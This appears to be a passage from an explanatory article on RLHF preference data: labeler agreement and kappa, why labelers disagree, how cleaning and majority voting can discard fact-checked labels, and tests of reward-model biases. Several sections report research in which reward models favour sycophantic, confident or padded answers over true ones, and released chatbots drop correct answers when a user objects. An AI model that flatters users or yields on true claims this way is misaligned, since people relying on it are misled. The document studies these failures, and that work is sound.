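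Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and had them compare clips of routes, varying only the question between groups. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the route that scored more points during the clip. Asking about decision-making produced a smaller shift that was not significant.

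Each group had only nine people, and the routes contained no factual claims. But changing a few words in the question affected what the system learned, at least in this game. Reward functions trained on answers to the reworded questions led to near-optimal play more often than those trained on answers to the neutral question.

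## How often labelers disagree, and what disagreement does to the data

Developers rarely know which answer in a pair is true, so they can't count their labelers' mistakes. But they can have two people label the same pair and see whether they agree, so published datasets often come with agreement figures instead of error rates. Some developers also clean their data by removing conflicting labels. Whether this brings the remaining labels closer to the truth depends on why the labelers disagreed.

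### Correcting agreement for chance

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the probability that two randomly selected judges agree on a randomly selected question. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. But two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement rises above chance, as a share of the distance to perfect agreement:

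```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)
      ≈ 0.45
```

A kappa of 0 means that labelers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. InstructGPT's labelers had a kappa a little under 0.5. That value depends on how often they would agree by chance. The labelers could also mark ties, and if they had used all three options equally often, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be 0.59.

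Agreement can also give a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each labeler independently picks it with probability a. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 72.6% then implies that a is about either 0.84 or 0.16, because labelers who are usually wrong can agree as often as labelers who are usually right.

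### Agreement in other datasets

Even skilled people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier summarization project in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labelers who had not taken the screening test, and these labelers agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3%) than the screened ones did.

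*Chatbot Arena* (2024), which bears more directly on truth, describes a website where users vote between two models' answers. The researchers asked experts to judge some of the same pairs and to fact-check the answers carefully with tools such as search engines. Users agreed with experts 72–83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time in one set of comparisons and 89.8% in another. The researchers attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and the experts' own disagreements mostly to prompts with no single correct answer.

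Counting ties can change these figures considerably. *VisionArena* (2024) describes a similar platform for questions about images. Its users agreed with experts on 72% of comparisons without ties, but on only 56% with ties included. For pairs of experts, the figures were 77% and 59%.

Datasets with graded scales often report a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), labels of −1 and 1 count as a small disagreement even though the labelers preferred different answers, so weighted figures are not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 0.45.

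| Labels | Weighted kappa before cleaning | Weighted kappa after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, preferences | 0.27 | — |
| HelpSteer2, correctness scores | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, preferences | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, preferences | — | 0.89 |

The three HelpSteer datasets come from the chipmaker Nvidia. For the earliest, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), labelers scored each answer on several qualities. They initially agreed about as much on correctness (0.472) as on helpfulness (0.465), although correctness is closer to a question of fact.

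The most recent dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has the highest agreement figure, 0.89. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code. They encouraged labelers to check claims online but barred them from using language models. They credit the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of labels that disagreed. They did not measure these effects separately, so the figure does not show that checking claims raised agreement.

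### Why labelers disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between labelers, traces it to the data, the task and the labelers themselves. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), gives the most detailed breakdown for preference data. They studied MultiPref, in which four people labeled each pair, and HelpSteer2, including labels that Nvidia had discarded. Labelers disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the split pairs and sorted the causes into ten types, though a pair could have more than one.

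| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
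| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Of their categories of disagreement, only errors are directly about truth. Labelers disagree over errors because some miss them and others notice them but consider them unimportant. Multiplying the shares suggests that labelers visibly disagreed over an error in about 5–6% of all pairs in each dataset. Many more pairs could contain errors, because an error that every labeler missed would not cause a disagreement.

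Some of the other categories affect truth indirectly. One MultiPref prompt was a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". One answer falsely said it was impossible to evaluate, and the other tried to interpret it. Length matters because crowdworkers can prefer a long answer with major errors to a short correct one, as Wu and Aji's experiment showed.

The table shows how the answers differ, but not why a labeler chose a particular one. Carelessness is one explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person scored the same chatbot reply, which merely repeated the user's words, 91 on one occasion and 50 on another. If such lapses are equally likely in every direction, they are random errors and only weaken the signal.

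Careful labelers can disagree when a prompt is ambiguous. When two models were asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one described itself as a server, while the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Neither answer is false, so labelers' disagreement here contains no information about truth.

Labelers can also read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one labeler may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. A labeler who takes it to mean informative probably gives a wrong date more weight. Clearer guidance may reduce such disagreement. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues explained how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether an answer's coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation. Agreement on coherence rose from 0.17 to 0.39, but they also removed unreliable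 labelers and outlying labels during this period, so the rise can't be attributed to the clarifications alone.

Differences in values mainly affect judgments about harm and refusals. *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, shows that the ratings depend on both the prompt and the labeler's perspective. Two people who have their facts right can still disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss physically disciplining a pet.

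When labelers disagree because they know different facts, by contrast, one can be right and the other wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user with expert knowledge of Italian comics who kept testing a chatbot until it invented something. A labeler without that knowledge might have preferred the invention, and a dataset would not show which label came from an expert.

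### When labelers contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label may not record a preference at all. They place labels on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about what a person values:

- A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, and reveals nothing.
- A *constructed preference* is a judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out, and reveals a little.
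- A *genuine preference* stays much the same when the question is repeated or reworded, and reveals the most.

They treat labels that result from confusion about the task as a separate category, called measurement artifacts, which also reveal nothing about values.

They looked for these in two datasets. In one, PRISM, people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be measurement artifacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the non-attitude cases, a person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

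Eight of the 44 cases involved factual questions, and the researchers classed seven of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no opinion. One person gave a score of 89, and later 15, to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game. That person may have had no opinion, but might also have wrongly come to believe that the explanation was false. The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so they don't show how often people score inconsistently.

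The second dataset was PluriHarms, whose labelers rate how harmful prompts are. One labeler gave the maximum rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Filtering out the labelers with the most inconsistent ratings left a stricter group and changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. On average, labelers with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did.

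For this result, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to a random selection of that person's ratings. They did not measure how often labelers contradicted themselves on the same prompt. A labeler who reasonably considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous would therefore look less consistent than one who rates both as dangerous. The researchers also simulated panels of five labelers. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent labelers and for 11 when they included only the less consistent ones. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

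The result shows that a majority label can depend heavily on which labelers a developer keeps. This is probably true of factual questions too, though the percentage may differ. PluriHarms contains ratings of prompts, not answers, from English-speaking labelers in the United States. Harm judgments have no answer key, so the study can't show whether filtering made the labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

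For facts, consistency could be misleading. A filter based on repeated questions would keep a labeler who firmly believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and so prefers the false answer every time. It might remove a labeler who guessed the first time and changed their label after looking up the answer.

### What happens to split labels

In InstructGPT's labeling interface, Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to mark ties when two answers seemed similar in quality, and they dropped those ties before training the reward model. Whether dropping ties helps depends on who marks them. In the bridge example, the true answer wins 43% of comparisons when 20% of labelers check the date. If half of the labelers who don't check mark a tie because they can't tell which answer is right, the true answer wins 52% of the remaining comparisons. If half of the labelers who do check mark a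 tie because they consider a two-year error trivial, it wins 37%.

A developer can also disallow ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) required labelers to choose a winner unless neither answer was valid, to discourage them from staying neutral and make them look more closely at small differences. Labelers could skip a task they felt unable to rate, but as with Lambert's instructions, this helps only if they realize what they don't know.

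When several people label the same pair, developers commonly keep the majority's choice. Suppose three people compare the two answers about the bridge. One finds the opening date in the town's records and picks the true answer. The other two don't check and pick the false one. The majority label favors the false answer, and the final dataset doesn't show that the only person who checked disagreed.

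This won't happen every time, because people who don't check sometimes pick the true answer anyway. Suppose exactly one labeler in each group of three checks and, as before, 95% of checkers and 30% of the others pick the true answer. Then 51.7% of individual labels favor the true answer, but only 48.9% of majority labels do, so majority voting makes the false answer the more common choice.

Majority voting also hides how close the vote was, because a two-to-one vote produces the same training label as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on these combined labels scored two answers nearly as far apart when labelers disagreed as when they agreed. For one such model, trained on HelpSteer2, the average difference was 1.57 points when labelers agreed on the winner and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Even when models were trained on every individual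 label, the gap between two scores was still no better than chance at identifying pairs on which labelers had significantly disagreed.

They then trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models identified contested pairs better than single-score models did, and predicted labelers' choices about as well. Such a model could flag the bridge pair for review, but its output would not show which labeler had checked the facts.

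Nvidia's cleaning method for HelpSteer2-Preference goes further than majority voting. Three to five people labeled each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels, averaged them, and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. They also left out pairs whose average rounded to zero. These steps raised the weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. They would remove many careless labels, but they could also remove the labels of people who had checked the facts.

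Suppose five people compare the bridge answers, with negative numbers favoring the false date. Three don't check the date and choose −2, −2 and −1. Two look it up and choose 2 and 3. The method keeps the three most similar labels, −2, −2 and −1, so the final label is −2, in favor of the false answer. The labels it keeps agree closely because it has removed the labels from both people who knew the date.

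Developers may also remove labelers altogether. During the work on HelpSteer2, Nvidia's contractor discarded the labels of people who consistently disagreed with others. This could exclude a careful labeler if nobody else in the group checked facts. On pairs like the one about the bridge, two labelers who don't check agree with each other 58% of the time, but each agrees only 32% of the time with a labeler who does.

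If most labelers check facts, the same cleaning methods mainly remove mistakes. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data also produced a reward model that scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 73.9% for the same base model trained on data from Bai and colleagues' assistant project at Anthropic. But the datasets also differed in their prompts, answers and labeling methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cleaning.

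Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeler each, so there were no disagreements to clean up. Researchers can look for doubtful labels in such data by checking where a trained reward model contradicts them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this with the Anthropic data. A reward model trained partly on these labels still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the label both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of those where it contradicted the label both times. *SEAL* attributes the contradictions partly to noisy or ambiguous data. However, two models can share a bias, and GPT-4 Turbo was judging helpfulness and harmlessness, not checking facts.

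### Labelers who agree and are wrong

Agreement measures *reliability*, which is whether different labelers, or the same labeler on different days, give the same label. *Validity* is whether the label measures what the developer wants to know, such as which answer is more accurate. If every labeler believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and prefers answers that say so, their labels are reliable but not valid.

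Agreement can even fall as labels become more accurate. The table uses the rates from the bridge example.

| Labelers who check | Comparisons the true answer wins | How often two labelers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 58% |
| 20% | 43% | 51% |
| 31% | 50% | 50% |
| 62% | 70% | 58% |
| 100% | 95% | 90.5% |

If a developer persuaded 20% of labelers to start checking facts, agreement would drop from 58% to 51%, and the developer might conclude that the new instructions had confused people. Agreement returns to 58% only when about 62% of labelers check. The same 58% agreement can therefore occur whether labelers usually prefer the false answer or the true one.

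Wu and Aji found that both crowdworkers and people with master's degrees had difficulty recognizing spelling and grammatical errors, so agreement between the two groups would not show that an answer was free of such errors.

Asking labelers to consider accuracy doesn't make their judgments valid. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to labelers now that nearly all answers are coherent. But the correctness scores reflect what labelers believed, so a shared misconception would raise both scores for a false answer. Labelers' overall impressions could also have influenced both scores, as Hosking and colleagues suspect happened in their study.

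Testing validity requires comparison with the facts, such as the expert checks in Chatbot Arena. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a smaller check of 50 conversations. The researchers identified 12 responses with factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly inaccurate numbers or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Some were "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat. Two labelers who looked up one of those figures could both find it confirmed, agree on the label and still be wrong.

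## Tests of what reward models prefer

Researchers can also test a finished reward model directly, because it will score any answer they give it. They keep the prompt fixed, change one property of the answer and see which version the model "prefers", meaning which it scores higher. *RewardBench* (2024), an early public test, counts a win when the answer verified as better gets the higher score. When one answer is better for factual or other clear reasons, a good reward model should score it higher every time.

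### Separating truth from tone

Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores to four answers about when the small-town bridge opened.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "It opened in 1909" (true) | 1.0 |
| "It opened in 1911" (false) | 0.7 |
| "Around 1909, but I am not certain" (true) | 0.2 |
| "Around 1911, but I am not certain" (false) | −0.1 |

When two answers have the same tone, the one with the true date scores 0.3 higher. But confident wording adds 0.8, so the confident false answer scores 0.5 higher than the hedged true one. A researcher who compared only those two answers might conclude that the reward model had learned the wrong date, when it had learned to reward confident wording.

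Researchers can compare a reward model's scores with the truth to find false answers that it scores above true ones, and with fresh human judgments to see whether people also prefer those false answers. If people do, the model is predicting them correctly and the labels need fixing. If people reject the false answers, the model has probably learned something from the labels that the labelers did not intend.

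### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy first in the labels and then in a reward model trained partly on them. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, from workers who were not expected to check many facts. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the human labels:

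```
P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ α_i · φ_i )
```

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the weight of that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, close to the 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer the labeler chose. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. All the effects were small. A single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by at most about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%.

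Agreeing with a user is not a fault when the user is right. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticize sycophancy research for not measuring how people perceive the answers, and note that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related concepts. The regression partly deals with this by holding truthfulness constant, but GPT-4 judged truthfulness. If GPT-4 missed a falsehood, the regression could attribute the answer's success to something else.

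Sharma and colleagues also tested known falsehoods. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "sound can travel through a vacuum", and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by how likely Anthropic's model Claude 2 rated each to be true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 then compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user with two kinds of correction.

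- A bare correction told the user the claim was wrong without further detail. The reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time.
- A helpful correction also explained why the claim was wrong. The reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The first result partly reflects a preference for explanation, since the bare correction lacked one. The sycophantic answers were also unusually strong, because the researchers generated 4,096 answers for each misconception and kept the one that scored highest with another of Anthropic's reward models. These percentages show how the reward model handles highly persuasive falsehoods, which are probably rarer in ordinary labeling. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true.

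Sharma and colleagues had five crowdworkers compare each sycophantic answer with a helpful correction, and barred them from using the internet. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because they could not look up the claims, the results do not show what they would have chosen after checking.

The reward model also sometimes favored sycophantic answers when truthful ones were available. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 answers to each prompt from a model told to be sycophantic and picked the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a scorer that always preferred a truthful answer. The reward model therefore scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one for roughly half of these misconceptions.

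The same reward model selected fewer sycophantic answers when a request for truthful answers was added to the start of the conversation. It could evidently detect some of the difference between truthful and sycophantic answers, but gave that difference too little weight without the request.

### Padding, jargon and vague claims

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that should not make an answer better: extra length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, so they had the model rewrite the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in the final pair had been through the same rewriting process.

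Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four public reward models. The models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than 50% of cases, which is worse than chance.

Reward models and people preferred the flattering answer at similar rates, but often in different cases, so they disagreed on 40.6% of those pairs. Three commercial language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing labelers with AI feedback could therefore make sycophancy worse.

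The 39.4% does not measure factual error, because the rewriting was meant to leave the substance of each answer unchanged and many of the flattery prompts concerned opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy. Vagueness has the clearest connection to truth. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may do well in training data because they are harder to prove false. A labeler who checks facts has less to object to in "The bridge opened in the early twentieth century" than in "It opened in 1909".

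All four reward models had been trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, an answer with a list beat one without 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without 54.4% of the time. In the test pairs, the reward models preferred the answer with a list 89.5% of the time.

The loss function explains how a moderate preference in the labels can become a near-universal one in the scores. If lists win 65.5% of comparisons and the reward model detects no other relevant difference between the answers, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. The answer with the list therefore scores higher in every such pair, even though the model correctly predicts that only 65.5% of labelers would choose it. A count of wins doesn't show how small the gap is, but training can magnify even a small gap.

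A reward model can also learn a bias that the labelers don't share, because they may have had good reasons for their choices. In ordinary data, a longer or more technical answer often contains more information. The reward model can learn to reward the length or the technical words instead, and then favor an answer that is merely padded. In the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

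To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues created counterfactual examples from training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, using GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer. They kept the original winner, so the answer with the feature lost in each new pair. Further training on these pairs reduced conflicts with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with little change in RewardBench scores.

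By feature, conflicts fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so pushing them away from both features overcorrected. Developers therefore need to measure people's preferences before deciding to train a model against a feature.

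### Confident wording

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4 mark which answers in Anthropic's data were more "authoritative", meaning written in a confident, commanding or forceful way that may lack nuance. In some of their checks, this feature predicted labelers' choices better than agreement with the user did.

This fits the experiments in which crowdworkers noticed fewer errors in assertive answers. But the regression shows only that confident wording is correlated with winning. The misleading election answer that Bai and colleagues' reward model scored above "I don't know" was also longer and more detailed, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence either. Isolating it would require sets like the four bridge answers, in which the same true and false claims appear in both tones.

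A taste for confidence is probably not inevitable, since InstructGPT's reward model may have learned to favor hedging instead.

### When the wrong answer looks better

RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh correctness. It has correct and incorrect answers to the same prompts, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork data and measured how often it scored the correct answer higher.

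| Style of the two answers | Correct answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Correct answer is more detailed or more formatted | 87.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% |
| Incorrect answer is more detailed or more formatted | 42.4% |

On RM-Bench, the reward model chose the correct answer less than half the time when style and correctness conflicted, so a single accuracy figure depends heavily on how the benchmark's creators paired the answers. Not all of these mistakes concern facts, because RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. The same reward model scored 77.4% on RewardBench 2, a broader test on which guessing would score much lower than 50%.

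*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 475 prompts about factuality. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some answers came from models responding normally, others from models told to make subtle factual errors. The researchers had two language models separately judge each answer's accuracy and kept only the answers on which both agreed.

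| Model, as tested in 2025 | Factuality | Average of all six subjects |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5, 72B) | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 77.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher average score than Claude Opus 4 but scored 15 points lower on factuality, so a developer who chose by the average could end up with a less accurate judge of facts. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

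The scores also depend on the two language models that supplied the answer key. Malik and colleagues spot-checked the models' verdicts, but any error the two shared could have entered the key as a correct answer. Dropping the answers they disagreed on probably removed some of the hardest cases. The benchmark is therefore a better test of plain mistakes than of claims such as the bridge's opening date, which a model may have no way to determine.

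Rewards designed for factuality can have similar faults. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares several and finds that they credit length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that benchmarks measure. One of them, FactGRPO, gives higher rewards to answers with more filler claims because its factuality term outweighs its relevance term, so a model could raise its score by adding true statements that don't help answer the question.

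### The right answer to a different question

A reward model can also prefer a true statement that answers a different prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* with pairs of prompts that looked alike but needed different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. "Read-only memory" is correct only for the ROM question.

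Researchers trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on questions and answers, translations, summaries and paraphrases. Given a prompt and two answers, the models preferred the matching answer only 53.6% of the time. Given an answer and two prompts, they scored the matching prompt higher 49.4% of the time. The human baseline, from three of the researchers voting on 100 examples, was about 82% on both tasks.

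One likely reason is that training pairs contain two answers to the same prompt. If the better answer can usually be recognized from its wording alone, the reward model can predict many labels without learning how the answer relates to the question. Accurate labels might not prevent this, because the data would still lack pairs in which a good answer to one question loses as a response to another.

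Shen and colleagues tried replacing words in the training answers with synonyms and averaging each score with the scores of similar training examples. Together, these changes raised the two results only to 57.3% and 54.1%.

Newer reward models seem much better at a similar task. One part of RewardBench 2 includes off-topic answers that a language model wrote in response to slightly altered prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the on-topic answer out of four 98.4% of the time. The two tests differ, but near-random scores from a 2023 model are poor evidence about today's reward models.

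### A political lean from labeled facts

Reward models can acquire unexpected preferences even from labels that record truth instead of people's opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims about people and things on Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset, for a total of 12 combinations.

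They then had these reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

Most political positions are neither true nor false, so this lean is not itself a learned falsehood. It matters because the truth-trained models developed it without any preference labels on political questions. If a developer found the same lean in an ordinary reward model, the obvious explanation of careless or partisan labelers could be wrong.

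Fulay and colleagues also tested whether political content in the training data caused the left lean. They found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the lean remained after they removed it. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labor unions but preferred right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty, so a different mix of test topics would have changed the average.

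The second explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words such as "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalize those words. Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that could use only sequences of up to three words, so it could learn phrasing but very little about facts. When trained on the facts written by language models, it leaned similarly to the full reward models, which suggests that style may explain their lean with that dataset. With the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to theirs.

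That leaves the base model as a possible source. Pythia may have learned during pretraining that certain political positions tend to appear alongside factual writing, and training on truth could then raise the scores of both. Fulay and colleagues think pretraining may have contributed, but they did not establish where the lean came from. They also cite earlier research in which base models leaned further right than fine-tuned ones, which makes it less likely that the reward models simply inherited the lean. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the political statements, may also have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual.

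Training the same base models with the true and false labels swapped would help settle whether the truth labels cause the left lean. If the lean came from an association between truth and left-leaning positions, the retrained models should lean right. If they still leaned left, the truth labels would probably not be responsible.

### Tracing a preference to labels or pretraining

If labels favor answers with a certain feature, that is initial evidence that a reward model learned its preference for the feature from them. Sharma and colleagues found that labels favored answers that agree with the user, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that they favored answers with lists. But the model may have had the preference before it saw any labels, and other features of the winning answers could explain the correlation.

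Changing the labels and retraining is a stronger test. The counterfactual examples reduced the preference for vague answers, but this doesn't show what caused the preference, because the examples could have reduced it whatever its cause.

Wang and colleagues tested the cause more directly by changing only how much each existing training pair counted. They estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect the reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then retrained the model with new weights chosen to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the correct answer did. Overall accuracy hardly changed. They chose the weights using RM-Bench itself, so the gain may be smaller on other tests.

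The new weights also worked when the researchers used them to train larger and smaller versions of Gemma 2, and partly worked on a Llama model. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the data, not just a quirk of one model. After reweighting, the reward model did much worse on safety prompts that a chatbot should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues used their method to trace most of that decline to a small class of training pairs, and confirmed this in another training run.

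The base model and training data also affect the results. A reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 81.3% on factuality, while one trained from the 8-billion-parameter version scored 74.3%. Preference data from Tülu, an open model project, was better for factuality than the Skywork data. A reward model's factual mistakes can therefore come from labels that favored falsehoods or from a base model that lacks the knowledge to recognize them.

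Researchers can check whether a preference predates the labels by looking for it in the base model. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from the base model to the released chatbot. They studied the language models themselves, but reward models built from them could inherit their tendencies.

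The tests showed two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. When the prompt included a claim about the answer, even base models shifted towards it, and they gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. The released models weighed sources in much the same order, matching the direction of the base models' preference in 196 of 200 comparisons. This deference therefore began in pretraining, before any labeler had compared two answers.

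When a user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

Even that change did not always come from preference labels. In the Tülu 3 family, the model was most likely to give in after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training then made it less likely to do so. In the OLMo 2 family, the model became more likely to give in at each stage. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that training, so the reward model may have strengthened an existing tendency.

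## Whether training on these rewards makes models less truthful

A reward model can score some false answers above true ones and still make a chatbot more truthful overall. Sharma and colleagues found that labelers were somewhat more likely to choose truthful answers, and InstructGPT produced fewer false statements than GPT-3. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper on language models, overstates the case when it argues that truth has no influence on what the model learns because RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth".

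### InstructGPT before and after training

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 in tests by Ouyang and colleagues, even though its labelers put helpfulness above truth when they ranked answers for training. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, its answers were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. These results suggest that putting helpfulness first did not make the reward model favor false answers in general.

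OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also covers a version trained only to imitate labelers' written answers, before any training against the reward model. The table combines OpenAI's figures for invented information across all model sizes with the paper's TruthfulQA scores for the largest models.

| Measure | GPT-3 | After imitation only | InstructGPT |
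|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA answers that were true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA answers that were true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

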